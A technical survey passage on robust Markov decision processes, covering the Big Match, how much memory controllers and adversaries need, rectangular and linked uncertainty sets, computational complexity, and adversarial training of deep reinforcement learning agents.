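The bottom right entry follows from a theorem that Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 for all finite stochastic games. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) point out in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that the strategies it relies on depend on the opponent's past moves in complicated ways. In the Big Match, no program with finitely many internal states can come arbitrarily close to one half against an opponent with memory.

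In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) adapt the Big Match to robust decision problems with a stationary adversary and show that, even when an S-rectangular uncertainty set is convex and compact, a policy may have to depend on time to achieve the highest guaranteed average reward. Earlier work on robust average rewards was limited to stationary policies and did not establish whether other policies could do better.

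### A guarantee that no policy attains

In other problems of this kind, no optimal policy exists. A smaller example shows how this can happen, though its set of two kernels is not convex. Under kernel 1, Top leads to a reward of 1 forever, and each round of Bottom succeeds with probability 0.4. Under kernel 2, Top leads to a reward of 0 forever, and each round of Bottom succeeds with probability 0.6. The reward for a success is set so that the long-run average from Bottom equals the success probability. A controller that knew the kernel would average 1 under kernel 1 and 0.6 under kernel 2, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.6.

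Suppose the controller plays Bottom for 100 rounds, then switches to Top forever if it has seen fewer than 50 successes and otherwise stays with Bottom. Under kernel 2 it switches to Top by mistake about 1.7 per cent of the time, so its gain is 0.59. Under kernel 1 its gain is about 0.98. A longer trial brings the guaranteed gain arbitrarily close to 0.6.

The controller can never reach exactly 0.6. To do so, it would need to have zero probability of ever playing Top under kernel 2. But any finite record of successes and failures that can occur under one kernel can also occur under the other, so the controller would never play Top under kernel 1 either, and its gain there would be 0.4. There is always a slightly better policy that waits a little longer before deciding.

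Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that optimal policies can fail to exist for convex, compact S-rectangular uncertainty sets. The practical harm is modest if the controller can get within any chosen margin of the optimal value, but the designer then has to fix that margin before choosing a policy.

### How much memory is enough against a fixed opponent?

A designer who does not know the right discount factor may want one policy that works for every discount factor close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor $\gamma$ above some threshold. It is Blackwell $\varepsilon$-optimal if it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for every $\gamma$ above some threshold, with total rewards multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to keep them on the scale of an average. An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a Blackwell optimal policy that is stationary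 and deterministic.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gave an upper bound on the threshold for ordinary and some robust problems, and left S-rectangular sets for later research. Grand-Clément and colleagues then showed that for every compact SA-rectangular set, a single stationary deterministic policy is Blackwell $\varepsilon$-optimal for every positive $\varepsilon$. An exactly Blackwell optimal policy exists for nearly all such sets used in practice, including those based on relative entropy. They also found that S-rectangular sets offer no such assurance, since in the Big Match every fixed stationary policy eventually loses its guarantee as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

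Grand-Clément and Vieille looked for the simplest memory that solves this problem when the adversary is stationary. They studied absorbing games, in which the state changes at most once, starting with a modified Big Match. The adversary has a third move, called Pass here, which gives a reward of one half and lets play continue whatever the controller does. The discounted value is still one half, but a clock is no longer enough memory for the controller.

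To see why, let $p_t$ be the probability that a timetable plays Top at step $t$, and let $m$ be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of Tops if play never stopped. The timetable would need incompatible values of $m$ to do well against two simple opponents.

If the adversary always plays Right, the controller earns 1 if it never plays Top and 0 otherwise. The choices in a timetable are independent, so the probability that the controller never plays Top is at most $e^{-m}$. To guarantee an expected reward of nearly one half, $m$ cannot be much above $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

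Now suppose the adversary plays Left with a small probability $q$ and otherwise plays Pass. Bottom then averages only $(1-q)/2$. The controller can make up the difference only by playing Top at the same moment as Left, which happens with probability at most $qm$. Its gain is therefore at most

$$\frac{1-q}{2} + qm\,\frac{1+q}{2} = \frac12 + \frac q2\,(m - 1 + qm).$$

For any $m$ below 1 this falls under one half once $q$ is small enough, so the controller needs $m$ to be about 1 or more. Working through the compromise at $m = 0.72$ shows that one of these opponents can hold any timetable to 0.487 or less. (The proof in the paper attaches the second opponent's payoffs to the wrong move and has a slip in one formula, but neither affects its conclusion.)

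A policy with two internal states does better. The controller tosses a coin at each step and plays Top until the first tails, when it switches to Bottom for good. It therefore plays Top zero times with probability 1/2, once with probability 1/4, twice with probability 1/8 and so on, for an average of 1. A timetable with the same average avoids Top altogether with probability at most $1/e$, or about 0.37, because it has no record of whether tails has already come up.

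Suppose the adversary plays Left, Right and Pass with fixed probabilities $\ell$, $r$ and $\rho$. The game survives the whole run of Tops only if each of them meets a Pass, which has probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\rho + \tfrac18\rho^2 + \dots = 1/(2-\rho)$. If it ends, it pays 1 with probability $\ell/(\ell+r)$. If it survives, Bottom earns $r + \rho/2$ on average. Since $\ell + r = 1-\rho$, the gain is

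$$\frac{1-\rho}{2-\rho}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ell+r} + \frac{r+\rho/2}{2-\rho} = \frac{\ell + r + \rho/2}{2-\rho} = \frac12,$$

whatever the probabilities. (If the adversary only ever plays Pass, the gain is one half anyway.) The controller does not need to watch the adversary at all. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that a two-phase policy of this sort comes within any $\varepsilon$ of the discounted value in every absorbing game where a permanent change requires a risky move from both sides, and can occur whenever both make one.

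The rule fails if the adversary can end the game alone. Suppose Pass fixes the reward at one half forever, whatever the controller does, and let $f$ be the probability that a policy that ignores the adversary's moves ever plays Top. The policy earns $f$ if the adversary always plays Left. If the adversary instead plays Right with a tiny chance of Pass at each step, Top almost always comes before Pass if it comes at all. The gain is then close to 0 with probability $f$ and one half otherwise, which averages about $(1-f)/2$. Because the smaller of $f$ and $(1-f)/2$ is at most 1/3, no such policy can guarantee more than 1/3.

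A controller that watches can play Bottom for a long trial period and then play Top only if Left has been more common than Right. Its guarantee approaches one half as the trial gets longer.

| Adversary's third move | Stationary policy | Clock | Two internal states, ignoring the adversary | Watching the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pass, and play continues | 0 | at most 0.487 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
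| Pass, and play ends | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2, to within any margin |

All of these figures are guaranteed gains against a stationary adversary. In a robust decision problem the controller sees states rather than the adversary's moves, so the translation adds states that record what happened. Given these games, the usual division of policies into stationary, Markov and history-dependent looks too coarse, because "history-dependent" covers both a policy that remembers one coin toss and a policy that needs statistics on everything the environment has done.

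### When the gain depends on the starting state

If the ambiguity set is SA-rectangular, the controller does not need memory, even when mistakes are permanent. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every compact set of this kind, some stationary deterministic policy guarantees as high a gain as any history-dependent one, and that the max-min value is the same whether or not the adversary has memory. In the Big Match, for example, if the modeller lets the adversary choose separately for Top and Bottom, the adversary can make both moves fail. The value is then 0, and memory cannot raise it.

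The adversary may still have no best kernel. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example in which the controller has only one action. The start state pays 0, and at each step the process leaves it with a probability $c$ that the adversary chooses. The adversary can assign up to $c(1-c)$ of this probability to a state that pays −1 forever, and the rest goes to a state that pays 0 forever. If the adversary assigns the full $c(1-c)$, the gain is $-(1-c)$, which is −0.9 at $c = 0.1$ and −0.99 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$, the process never leaves the start state and the gain jumps to 0. The adversary can therefore bring the gain as close to −1 as it likes but cannot reach −1.

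A discounted adversary does not have this difficulty, because it loses by waiting. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its best choice is $c \approx 0.09$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best choice approaches $c = 0$, which does not harm the controller.

Without a worst kernel the problem has no saddle point, although the controller's guarantee is well defined. In September 2026, Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, worked out when stationary strategies do form one. "Multichain" means that the process can settle into separate groups of states with different average rewards, so the gain becomes a function $g(s)$ of the starting state. They replace the constant-gain equation with a pair:

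$$g(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,g(s'),$$

$$g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A_g(s)}\; \min_{p \in F_{s,a}} \left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')\,h(s') \right].$$

In the first equation, the controller and the adversary consider only the long-run gain. The set $A_g(s)$ contains the actions that attain its maximum, and $F_{s,a}$ contains the distributions that attain its minimum for action $a$. The second equation then uses immediate rewards and head starts $h$ to choose among these. The gain has to come first because a difference in average reward accumulates and eventually outweighs any one-off advantage.

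Every finite solution gives the optimal gain from every starting state. It also yields one stationary deterministic policy and one kernel that form a saddle point from every starting state, even if either opponent has full memory and randomises. The difficult part of the proof is limiting how much the adversary can benefit from picking distributions just outside $F_{s,a}$, which lower the current reward but slightly raise the controller's gain. This benefit is limited because the expected gain can rise only by a limited total amount over the whole run.

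The example without a worst kernel fails the test, as it should. Its robust gain from the start state is −1. In the first equation, the adversary's only minimising choice is $c = 0$, which keeps the process in the start state. The second equation then becomes $-1 + h = 0 + h$, which has no solution. If the limit on reaching the bad state were $0.9c$ instead of $c(1-c)$, every positive $c$ would allow a gain of −0.9. The equations would then have a solution, with $h$ higher by 0.9 at the start state than at the two final states, because the process spends at least one step in the start state at a reward of 0.

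Wang and Atia give a necessary and sufficient condition for a solution to exist, and several simpler sufficient conditions. One is that each set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every set that limits the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities) from an estimate is a polytope. Another condition is that every transition probability in the set is either zero or above some fixed positive level, so the adversary cannot make a transition arbitrarily rare without removing it.

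Sets based on relative entropy, such as Iyengar's, meet the second condition if they are too small for the adversary to remove any transition that the estimate allows. If the rarest transition has estimated probability $\hat p$, the radius must be below $-\ln(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.051 for $\hat p = 0.05$. In the earlier example with three states and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 0.030 after 100 observations, which is small enough. After 40 observations it is 0.075, which is too large to guarantee a solution, though one may still exist.

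These conditions matter less for the controller than for the adversary, because a stationary policy is optimal for any compact SA-rectangular set. They determine whether the adversary has a matching kernel and whether the two equations can certify the policy. Wang and Atia also derive a planning method from these equations and prove that it finds an optimal policy after finitely many steps, though the number of steps depends on the problem and may be unknown in advance. They tested the method on three models with three to six states, which is enough to check the theorem but not the method's speed on large problems. The theory assumes that the adversary sees each action before it responds. It cannot extend to all S-rectangular sets, because in the Big Match no stationary policy guarantees more than 0.

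## What happens when the uncertainty about different states is linked?

Most of the results so far rely on rectangularity, but many realistic ambiguity sets link the probabilities in different states. These links can only help the controller, but they make the worst case much harder to compute and can make memory useful where it was useless before.

### Where links come from

Sometimes one physical quantity affects many states. The probability that a robot's wheels slip may depend on the same unknown friction in every part of a building. Hidden traits work the same way, since a patient's genes are the same at every appointment. Wang and Si add that such factors often depend on one another and may affect the transition probabilities nonlinearly.

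Estimating the kernel from data can also link the uncertainty about different states, even when nothing in the environment links them. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the kernel that makes the recorded data most probable. The usual confidence region around that estimate limits a single quadratic expression in the errors for all states, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on how precise an estimate can be, to argue that statistically optimal uncertainty sets are often not rectangular.

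The difference can be large. Suppose a modeller has estimated one probability in each of 100 states from separate data, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the controller's loss is the sum of the errors. A joint 95 per cent region requires the squared errors to add up to at most $124.3\,\sigma^2$, which limits the loss to about $112\,\sigma$. A rectangular region with the same confidence must allow each error to reach $3.47\,\sigma$, and the adversary can push all 100 errors to that limit at once, so the loss can reach $347\,\sigma$.

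### Out and back in the same wind

A drone flies out to a point and back in a steady wind. It finishes the outward leg on time with probability $\theta$ and the return leg on time with probability $1-\theta$, because a wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other. The modeller knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Each leg finished on time counts as one success, without discounting.

If the adversary fixes $\theta$ once, the expected number of successes is $\theta + (1-\theta) = 1$ for any $\theta$. If it can choose $\theta$ separately in each state, it sets $\theta = 0$ on the way out and $\theta = 1$ on the way back, and the drone is never on time.

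The adversary's memory matters too. Suppose the drone is equally likely to start at either end, so the time no longer determines which leg it is flying.

| Adversary | Outward leg always first | Either leg first, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes $\theta$ for good | 1 | 1 |
| Follows a timetable for $\theta$, without seeing the current leg | 0 | 1 |
| Remembers the earlier leg, but does not see the current one | 0 | 1/2 |
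| Sees the current leg | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that remembers the first leg can infer the second, so it spoils one of the two legs. With an S-rectangular set, a stationary policy has the same worst case against all of these adversaries, but with a linked set the worst case can differ between them, even for a drone that has no decisions to make.

### The price of cutting the links

An adversary that sees the state before it chooses can take the probabilities for one state from one kernel and those for the next state from another. In effect it chooses from the S-rectangular enlargement of the set,

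$$\widetilde{\mathcal{P}} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains every block of probabilities that some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ has in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation minimises separately in each state, so it solves the problem for $\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}$ even if the modeller started from a smaller, linked set. Dynamic programming works again, but as with any loosened set, the guarantee may be lower than necessary. If $\theta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the drone can count on one success, while the enlargement promises only $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$.

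Enlarging the uncertainty set sometimes leaves the worst case unchanged. Suppose $\theta$ measures the state of the drone's battery and is the chance of success on both legs. The adversary then picks $\theta = 0.4$ for both, with or without the link, and the answer is 0.8 either way. The links matter only when the most harmful value of $\theta$ differs between states.

*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) turns this observation into a test for when dynamic programming over the enlargement gives the correct worst case for every stationary policy, whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. A compact set passes when, for every way of assigning costs to transitions, a single kernel in the set is worst in all states at once. A convex, compact set passes only if it is S-rectangular. The battery set fails because the modeller might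 reward punctuality on one leg and lateness on the other, and then, as in the wind example, no single kernel is worst on both legs.

### Memory on a convex linked set

A controller that may randomise gains nothing from memory when rewards are discounted and the uncertainty set is convex, compact and S-rectangular. It can gain from memory when the uncertainty about different states is linked. One example is a short process, again without discounting, in which a single $\theta$ between 0 and 1 governs three states.

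In state A, a test succeeds with probability $\theta$. After a success, the process moves to state B, where a second test succeeds with probability $1-\theta$ and gives a reward of 2 if it does. After a failure in A, the process waits instead, so that it reaches state C at the same time in both cases. In C, the controller chooses between $a_1$, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $\theta$, and $a_2$, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-\theta$.

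A controller that knows only the state and the time plays $a_1$ in C with some probability $x$ and expects

$$2\theta(1-\theta) + x\theta + (1-x)(1-\theta).$$

This is $1-x$ at $\theta = 0$ and $x$ at $\theta = 1$, so the best guarantee is 1/2, with $x = 1/2$. A controller that remembers the route can play $a_1$ if it passed through B and $a_2$ if it did not. It then expects

$$2\theta(1-\theta) + \theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2 = 1$$

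for every $\theta$. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy earns exactly 1 at $\theta = 1/2$.

In the keep-or-switch process, the adversary could prevent learning by choosing the half-and-half kernel. Here that choice maximises the probability of a double success, which gives the controller a reward of 2. Moving $\theta$ towards 0 or 1 makes that reward less likely but makes the first test more informative. If the modeller removes the links between states, the adversary can make the first test fail every time and still set $\theta = 1/2$ in C, and the value drops to 1/2 even for a controller with memory.

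### Why the worst case is hard to find

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for non-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may have to depend on history, and even finding the worst case of a given stationary policy can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément and colleagues take these two results as their starting point.

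The 3-SAT problem, a standard example of NP-hardness, shows where the difficulty comes from. Given yes-or-no variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. We can turn this into a decision process that picks a clause at random and checks its three terms in turn. The adversary chooses a number $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, so that the term "$x_i$" is true with probability $\theta_i$ and "not $x_i$" with probability $1-\theta_i$. The run ends without reward at the first true term, and gives a reward of 1 if all three terms are false.

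The adversary can hold the expected reward to 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, because a reward of 0 requires every clause to have a term that is certain to be true. The controller has no choices, so all the difficulty is in the adversary's problem, which remains hard even though the set of kernels is convex.

Removing the links makes the problem easy but the answer useless, because the value is then 0 for every puzzle. The adversary can make every term true wherever the process checks it, even if this makes $x_1$ true in one clause and false in another. With the links in place, the puzzle with three variables and all eight possible clauses has value 1/8, because any assignment makes exactly one clause false.

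Sometimes a modeller only wants to know the worst case of a fixed policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite a study that used robust decision processes to compare two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening, which didn't require finding a new policy.

### How hard are rectangular sets?

For comparison, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. It considers the threshold problem of deciding whether some policy guarantees at least a given discounted reward $\kappa$.

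For SA-rectangular sets of this kind, a linear program finds the worst case of a stationary deterministic policy in polynomial time. Since some policy of this type is optimal, a yes answer to the threshold problem can be verified by checking such a policy, so the problem is in NP. Robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy by computing the worst case of the current policy, switching to better actions where there are any, and repeating until there are none.

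Suilen and Pérez prove that this method takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. Their bound on the number of rounds is

$$|S|\,(|A|-1)\left(\left\lfloor \frac{|S|}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{|S|^2}{1-\gamma} \right\rfloor + 1\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and two actions it is 6,910 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 92,110 at $\gamma = 0.99$. One more nine in the discount factor adds a single digit to the input but multiplies the bound by more than ten, so the bound is not polynomial when $\gamma$ is part of the input.

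In experiments on a robust problem with 10,000 states, derived from a small grid game, policy iteration took seven or eight rounds and about 390 seconds, while a form of value iteration took 143 rounds and about 5,300 seconds. At 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory and value iteration reached its two-hour time limit.

S-rectangular sets may require randomised policies, and the proof for deterministic policies does not carry over. For convex S-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. This upper bound on the difficulty does not prove that exact answers are easier to find than for linked sets, since PSPACE also contains NP-hard problems. The practical advantage of rectangular sets is that dynamic programming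 approaches the value at a known rate.

Even SA-rectangular problems are not known to be solvable in polynomial time when the discount factor may vary. A polynomial-time algorithm for their threshold problem would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

### Limiting the number of deviations

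One compromise gives the adversary a budget. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, looks for linked sets that are neither as conservative as rectangular sets nor as hard to solve as general ones. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in slides that share their paper's title, describe the model as having a finite horizon and transition probabilities that can change at most $k$ times.

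Suppose a shop expects at most one failed delivery over two days. On the first day, a delivery earns 1 if it arrives and nothing if it fails. On the second day, the shop can order again, which earns 3 if the goods arrive and nothing otherwise, or buy locally for a guaranteed profit of 1.

The best policy is to buy locally if the first delivery arrived and to order again if it failed. In the first case, the shop earns $1 + 1 = 2$. In the second, the adversary has used up its only failure, so the shop earns $0 + 3 = 3$. The guarantee is therefore 2. Without memory of the first day, the shop can guarantee only 5/3, by ordering again with probability 1/3. If the number of failures were unlimited, the guarantee would be 1.

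The remaining budget depends on past deviations, so the controller needs memory here, but very little. If the controller can see each deviation when it happens, the modeller can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and use dynamic programming on the larger problem, which has at most $k+1$ copies of each original state.

### Sharing a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément take a different approach in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*. They assume that a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. In an r-rectangular set, each row of the kernel is a weighted average

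$$p_{s,a} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{s,a}\, w^i,$$

where the weights $u^i_{s,a}$ are known and the adversary chooses each factor $w^i$, itself a distribution over next states, from its own set. The same factors appear in many states, so the states are linked.

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, these links do not weaken the adversary. Let $V$ be the values of the next states. The expected future value after action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted average of the numbers $w^i \cdot V$, with nonnegative weights. The adversary therefore makes each $w^i \cdot V$ as small as possible, and the same choice is worst for the controller in every state.

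Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that such a set has the same worst case as its SA-rectangular enlargement, so the links do not reduce caution. For convex sets of this type, stationary policies are optimal among all policies, and an adversary that can change the kernel does no more harm than one that cannot. The factor model may still lead to less caution than a separate margin of error around every probability, because it can exclude many rows that such margins would allow.

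The drone example shows why the condition on rewards is needed. Suppose one factor describes the wind, which blows outward with probability $\theta$ and homeward otherwise. If the next state records only the wind, the set is r-rectangular. But the reward for an outward wind is 1 on the first leg and 0 on the second, so it depends on the next state as well as the current one, and the enlargement again gives 0 instead of 1. Giving each leg its own success state would remove that dependence, but the adversary would then have to choose two linked factors, so the set would no longer be r-rectangular.

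### Searching for a policy directly

Policy-gradient methods do not need a robust Bellman equation. They start with a policy, search for a kernel under which it performs badly, adjust the action probabilities to increase the return under that kernel, and repeat. The search for a bad kernel is the NP-hard step. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* offers a slow method that finds the true worst case and a fast one that approximates it, with an error that depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. Its full algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes sixteen times as many steps.

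Some linked sets are easier. Wang and Si mention work by Kumar and colleagues on sets that limit the overall size of the errors across all states. When the limit applies to the sum of the absolute errors, computing a policy's worst case takes only polynomial time.

These gradient methods search for the best stationary policy, but on a linked set a controller with memory may be able to guarantee more. In the process with states A, B and C, the best stationary policy guarantees 1/2, while a policy that remembers the result of one test guarantees 1. Wang and Si show that when only the long-run average counts and the kernel is fixed, a policy that learns well enough under every kernel in the set is optimal, even if the set is linked. Such a policy never has to compute the worst kernel.

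## Does the adversary's memory matter for trained deep reinforcement learning agents?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The state spaces are too large to solve the robust Bellman equation exactly, so researchers often train a second network as the adversary and measure how far it lowers the reward. In a small game that can be solved exactly, changing only the adversary's memory changes the game's value. The best-known experiments with trained networks do not isolate this effect, because they also change the speed of the disturbance, the training method or the controller's own memory.

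### A game solved with and without memory

Much of this research concerns attacks on observations. The adversary leaves the transition probabilities alone and changes what the controller sees, within set limits. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study such attacks when both sides may remember the past. ("SA" here stands for "state-adversarial" and has nothing to do with SA-rectangular sets.)

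The worked example has two steps. The controller first picks A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. The adversary sees the true state and may report 1 or 2 in state 1, 2 or 3 in state 2, and 3 or 1 in state 3. The controller then either bets that the state is 2, for a reward of 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, or plays safe, for a reward of −1 in state 2 and 0 in the other states.

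An adversary that remembers the first action can make its reports useless by always reporting 3 after A and 2 after B. Betting then averages 0 and playing safe averages −0.5, so the value is 0. A Markov adversary cannot follow both rules, because they require different reports in state 2. Its best compromise is to report 2 and 3 equally often there. One time in four, the controller can then tell from the report that the state is 2, and wins 2. Otherwise the controller plays safe and loses 1 with probability 1/4. The value is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$.

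The controller needs memory too, because a report of 2 identifies the state only after action A, and a report of 3 only after action B. It can guarantee 0.25 against any Markov adversary by choosing A or B with equal probability and betting only when the report identifies the state. If it forgets its first action, it can do no better than always betting, which earns 0 on average.

| Max-min value | Adversary Markov | Adversary history-dependent |
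|---|---|---|
| **Controller Markov** | 0 | 0 |
| **Controller history-dependent** | 0.25 | 0 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues give a value of 0.25 when neither the controller nor the adversary has memory, but this is the min-max value, which assumes the adversary commits first. The memoryless controller policy in their paper would average −1.5 against an adversary that could still change its reports.

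Observation attacks also limit what memory can do, because the controller remembers only what the adversary chose to report. In another of the paper's examples, with $\gamma = 0.99$, no single policy is best from every starting state, even with full memory. A policy that always plays the first of two actions guarantees 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, while mixing the two actions equally guarantees 50 from every state. To earn anything from state 1, a controller must at some point try the second action after a run of reports of state 1. An adversary in state 3 can send the same reports and trick the controller into giving up a reward of 1 per step.

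The most realistic test in the paper is a short version of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions and two starting screens similar enough for the adversary to make one look like the other. The value is 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides have memory and about 0.759 when neither does. Memory therefore helps the controller more than the adversary in this test, but the experiment changes both sides' memory at once.

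If only the controller remembered, the value would be at least 0.817, because losing its memory cannot help the adversary, and at most 0.857, because the adversary can always report honestly. Against a controller with memory, the adversary's memory can therefore lower the value by at most 0.04. These numbers come from a search algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the exact value, not from trained networks. In random test games, every two extra steps made the search 20 to 30 times slower.

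### What deep learning methods let each side remember

Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017 to train policies that cope with changes in mass, length or friction. The controller and the adversary train against each other in a simulator, where the adversary acts directly on the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process whenever this adversary is held fixed. Memory then has no value during training, although it could help a controller learn about a robot whose friction is unknown but constant.

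Later methods differ in what the adversary controls and in what each side can use.

| Method | What varies | Controller uses | Adversary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned disturbance | forces on the system | current state | current state |
| Learned observation attack | reported state | current report, or a record of past reports | current true state |
| Time-coupled disturbance | reports, actions or both | recurrent network | recurrent network, with a limit on change per step |
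| Time-constrained parameters | physical parameters | current state, one past step, or the true parameters | current state, action and parameters |
| Randomised simulator | physical parameters | current state, or a record of the episode | nothing; the parameters come from a random draw |

A recurrent network carries an internal summary from one step to the next, so it can respond to the past. These experiments usually use an LSTM (long short-term memory) network.

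### Attacks on what the controller sees

Several of the same researchers had proved in 2020 that the best attack on a fixed stationary policy is an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the adversary's actions are the states it reports to the agent. The best stationary attack therefore does as much harm as any attack with memory, for the same reason that Iyengar's static and dynamic adversaries do equal harm to a stationary policy.

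Memory can help the controller, by contrast. Zhang and colleagues prove that a controller facing a fixed observation attack has a partially observed problem, in which past reports can carry information about the true state. In their example, a robot moves on a small grid and the adversary may report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. The attack repeatedly drives the ordinary optimal policy into a trap. A policy with eight internal states, computed against the same attack, reaches the target with almost no loss.

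The theorem about stationary attacks no longer applies once the controller has a memory. The adversary's decision problem then includes what the controller remembers, so an attack based only on the true state may miss the worst case. The training algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses an attack based only on the true state.

They trained controllers with and without memory on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, alternating updates to the controller and the adversary. For each setting they trained 21 controllers, attacked each in six ways, and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives average rewards per episode, with the lowest score under any attack in the last two columns.

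| Task | No attack, no memory | No attack, LSTM | Worst attack, no memory | Worst attack, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,559 | 3,487 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 3,138 | 3,920 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | 4,894 | 5,612 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,417 | 5,766 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

The controllers with memory do better under attack on all four tasks, and Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But they also do better without an attack. On Ant the gain is 718 without an attack and 683 with one, and on HalfCheetah it is 349 without and 315 with. The gain is larger under attack only on Walker2d. The LSTM may simply have learned to move better, which would raise both scores even if it had not learned to handle false reports.

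Memory also mattered less than smoothness on two of the tasks. Penalizing the network for changing its action in response to small changes in the observation raised the LSTM's worst score from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. Without adversarial training, an LSTM gave no reliable protection, and its worst score on HalfCheetah was −886, compared with −660 for a network without memory.

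### Disturbances that cannot jump

Standard attacks can push a robot hard to the left at one step and hard to the right at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, rule this out. Their adversary adds a disturbance $p_t$ to the observation or the action, subject to

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon,$$

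usually with $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$. A full reversal from one extreme to the other then takes at least ten steps.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of policies for each side and repeatedly trains a new one against a mixture of the opponent's. Both sides use an LSTM. On the four robots above and a fifth, Humanoid, GRAD scored 45 per cent higher on average than the strongest baseline under coupled attacks on observations. Under attacks on the robot's actions, it led on Humanoid by 17 per cent for ordinary disturbances and 40 per cent for coupled ones.

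Another experiment in the paper uses a "short-term memorised attack", which keeps each disturbance close to the average of the last ten. The baselines are PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the controller and the adversary, and WocaR, which trains for an estimated worst case without a separate adversary.

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
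| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD scores higher than the better baseline on every task, by 5 per cent on HalfCheetah and up to 36 per cent on Humanoid. The longer record only restricts this adversary's next disturbance and gives it no new information about the controller, so the experiment doesn't show what an adversary gains by remembering. The number of training steps also differed. GRAD had 10 or 20 million, depending on the task, while the alternating baselines had 2 or 10 million.

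A test of different values of $\bar\epsilon$ shows how far measured scores can be from the true worst case. The WocaR controller scored lower against a tightly coupled adversary than against a loosely coupled one. But the loosely coupled adversary can use every attack available to the tightly coupled one, so its best attack must do at least as much harm. Liang and colleagues explain that the tighter limit leaves fewer attacks to search, which helps training find a strong one. Memory also gives an adversary more attacks to search, so a trained adversary with memory could look weaker than one without, even though its best possible attack is at least as harmful.

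### Physical parameters that drift slowly

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, applies a similar limit to the environment itself. The adversary controls three physical parameters of each robot, such as masses, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the main test it can change them by at most 0.001 per step, so it needs at least 1,000 steps to move one across its whole range. This adversary falls between the stationary and Markov adversaries.

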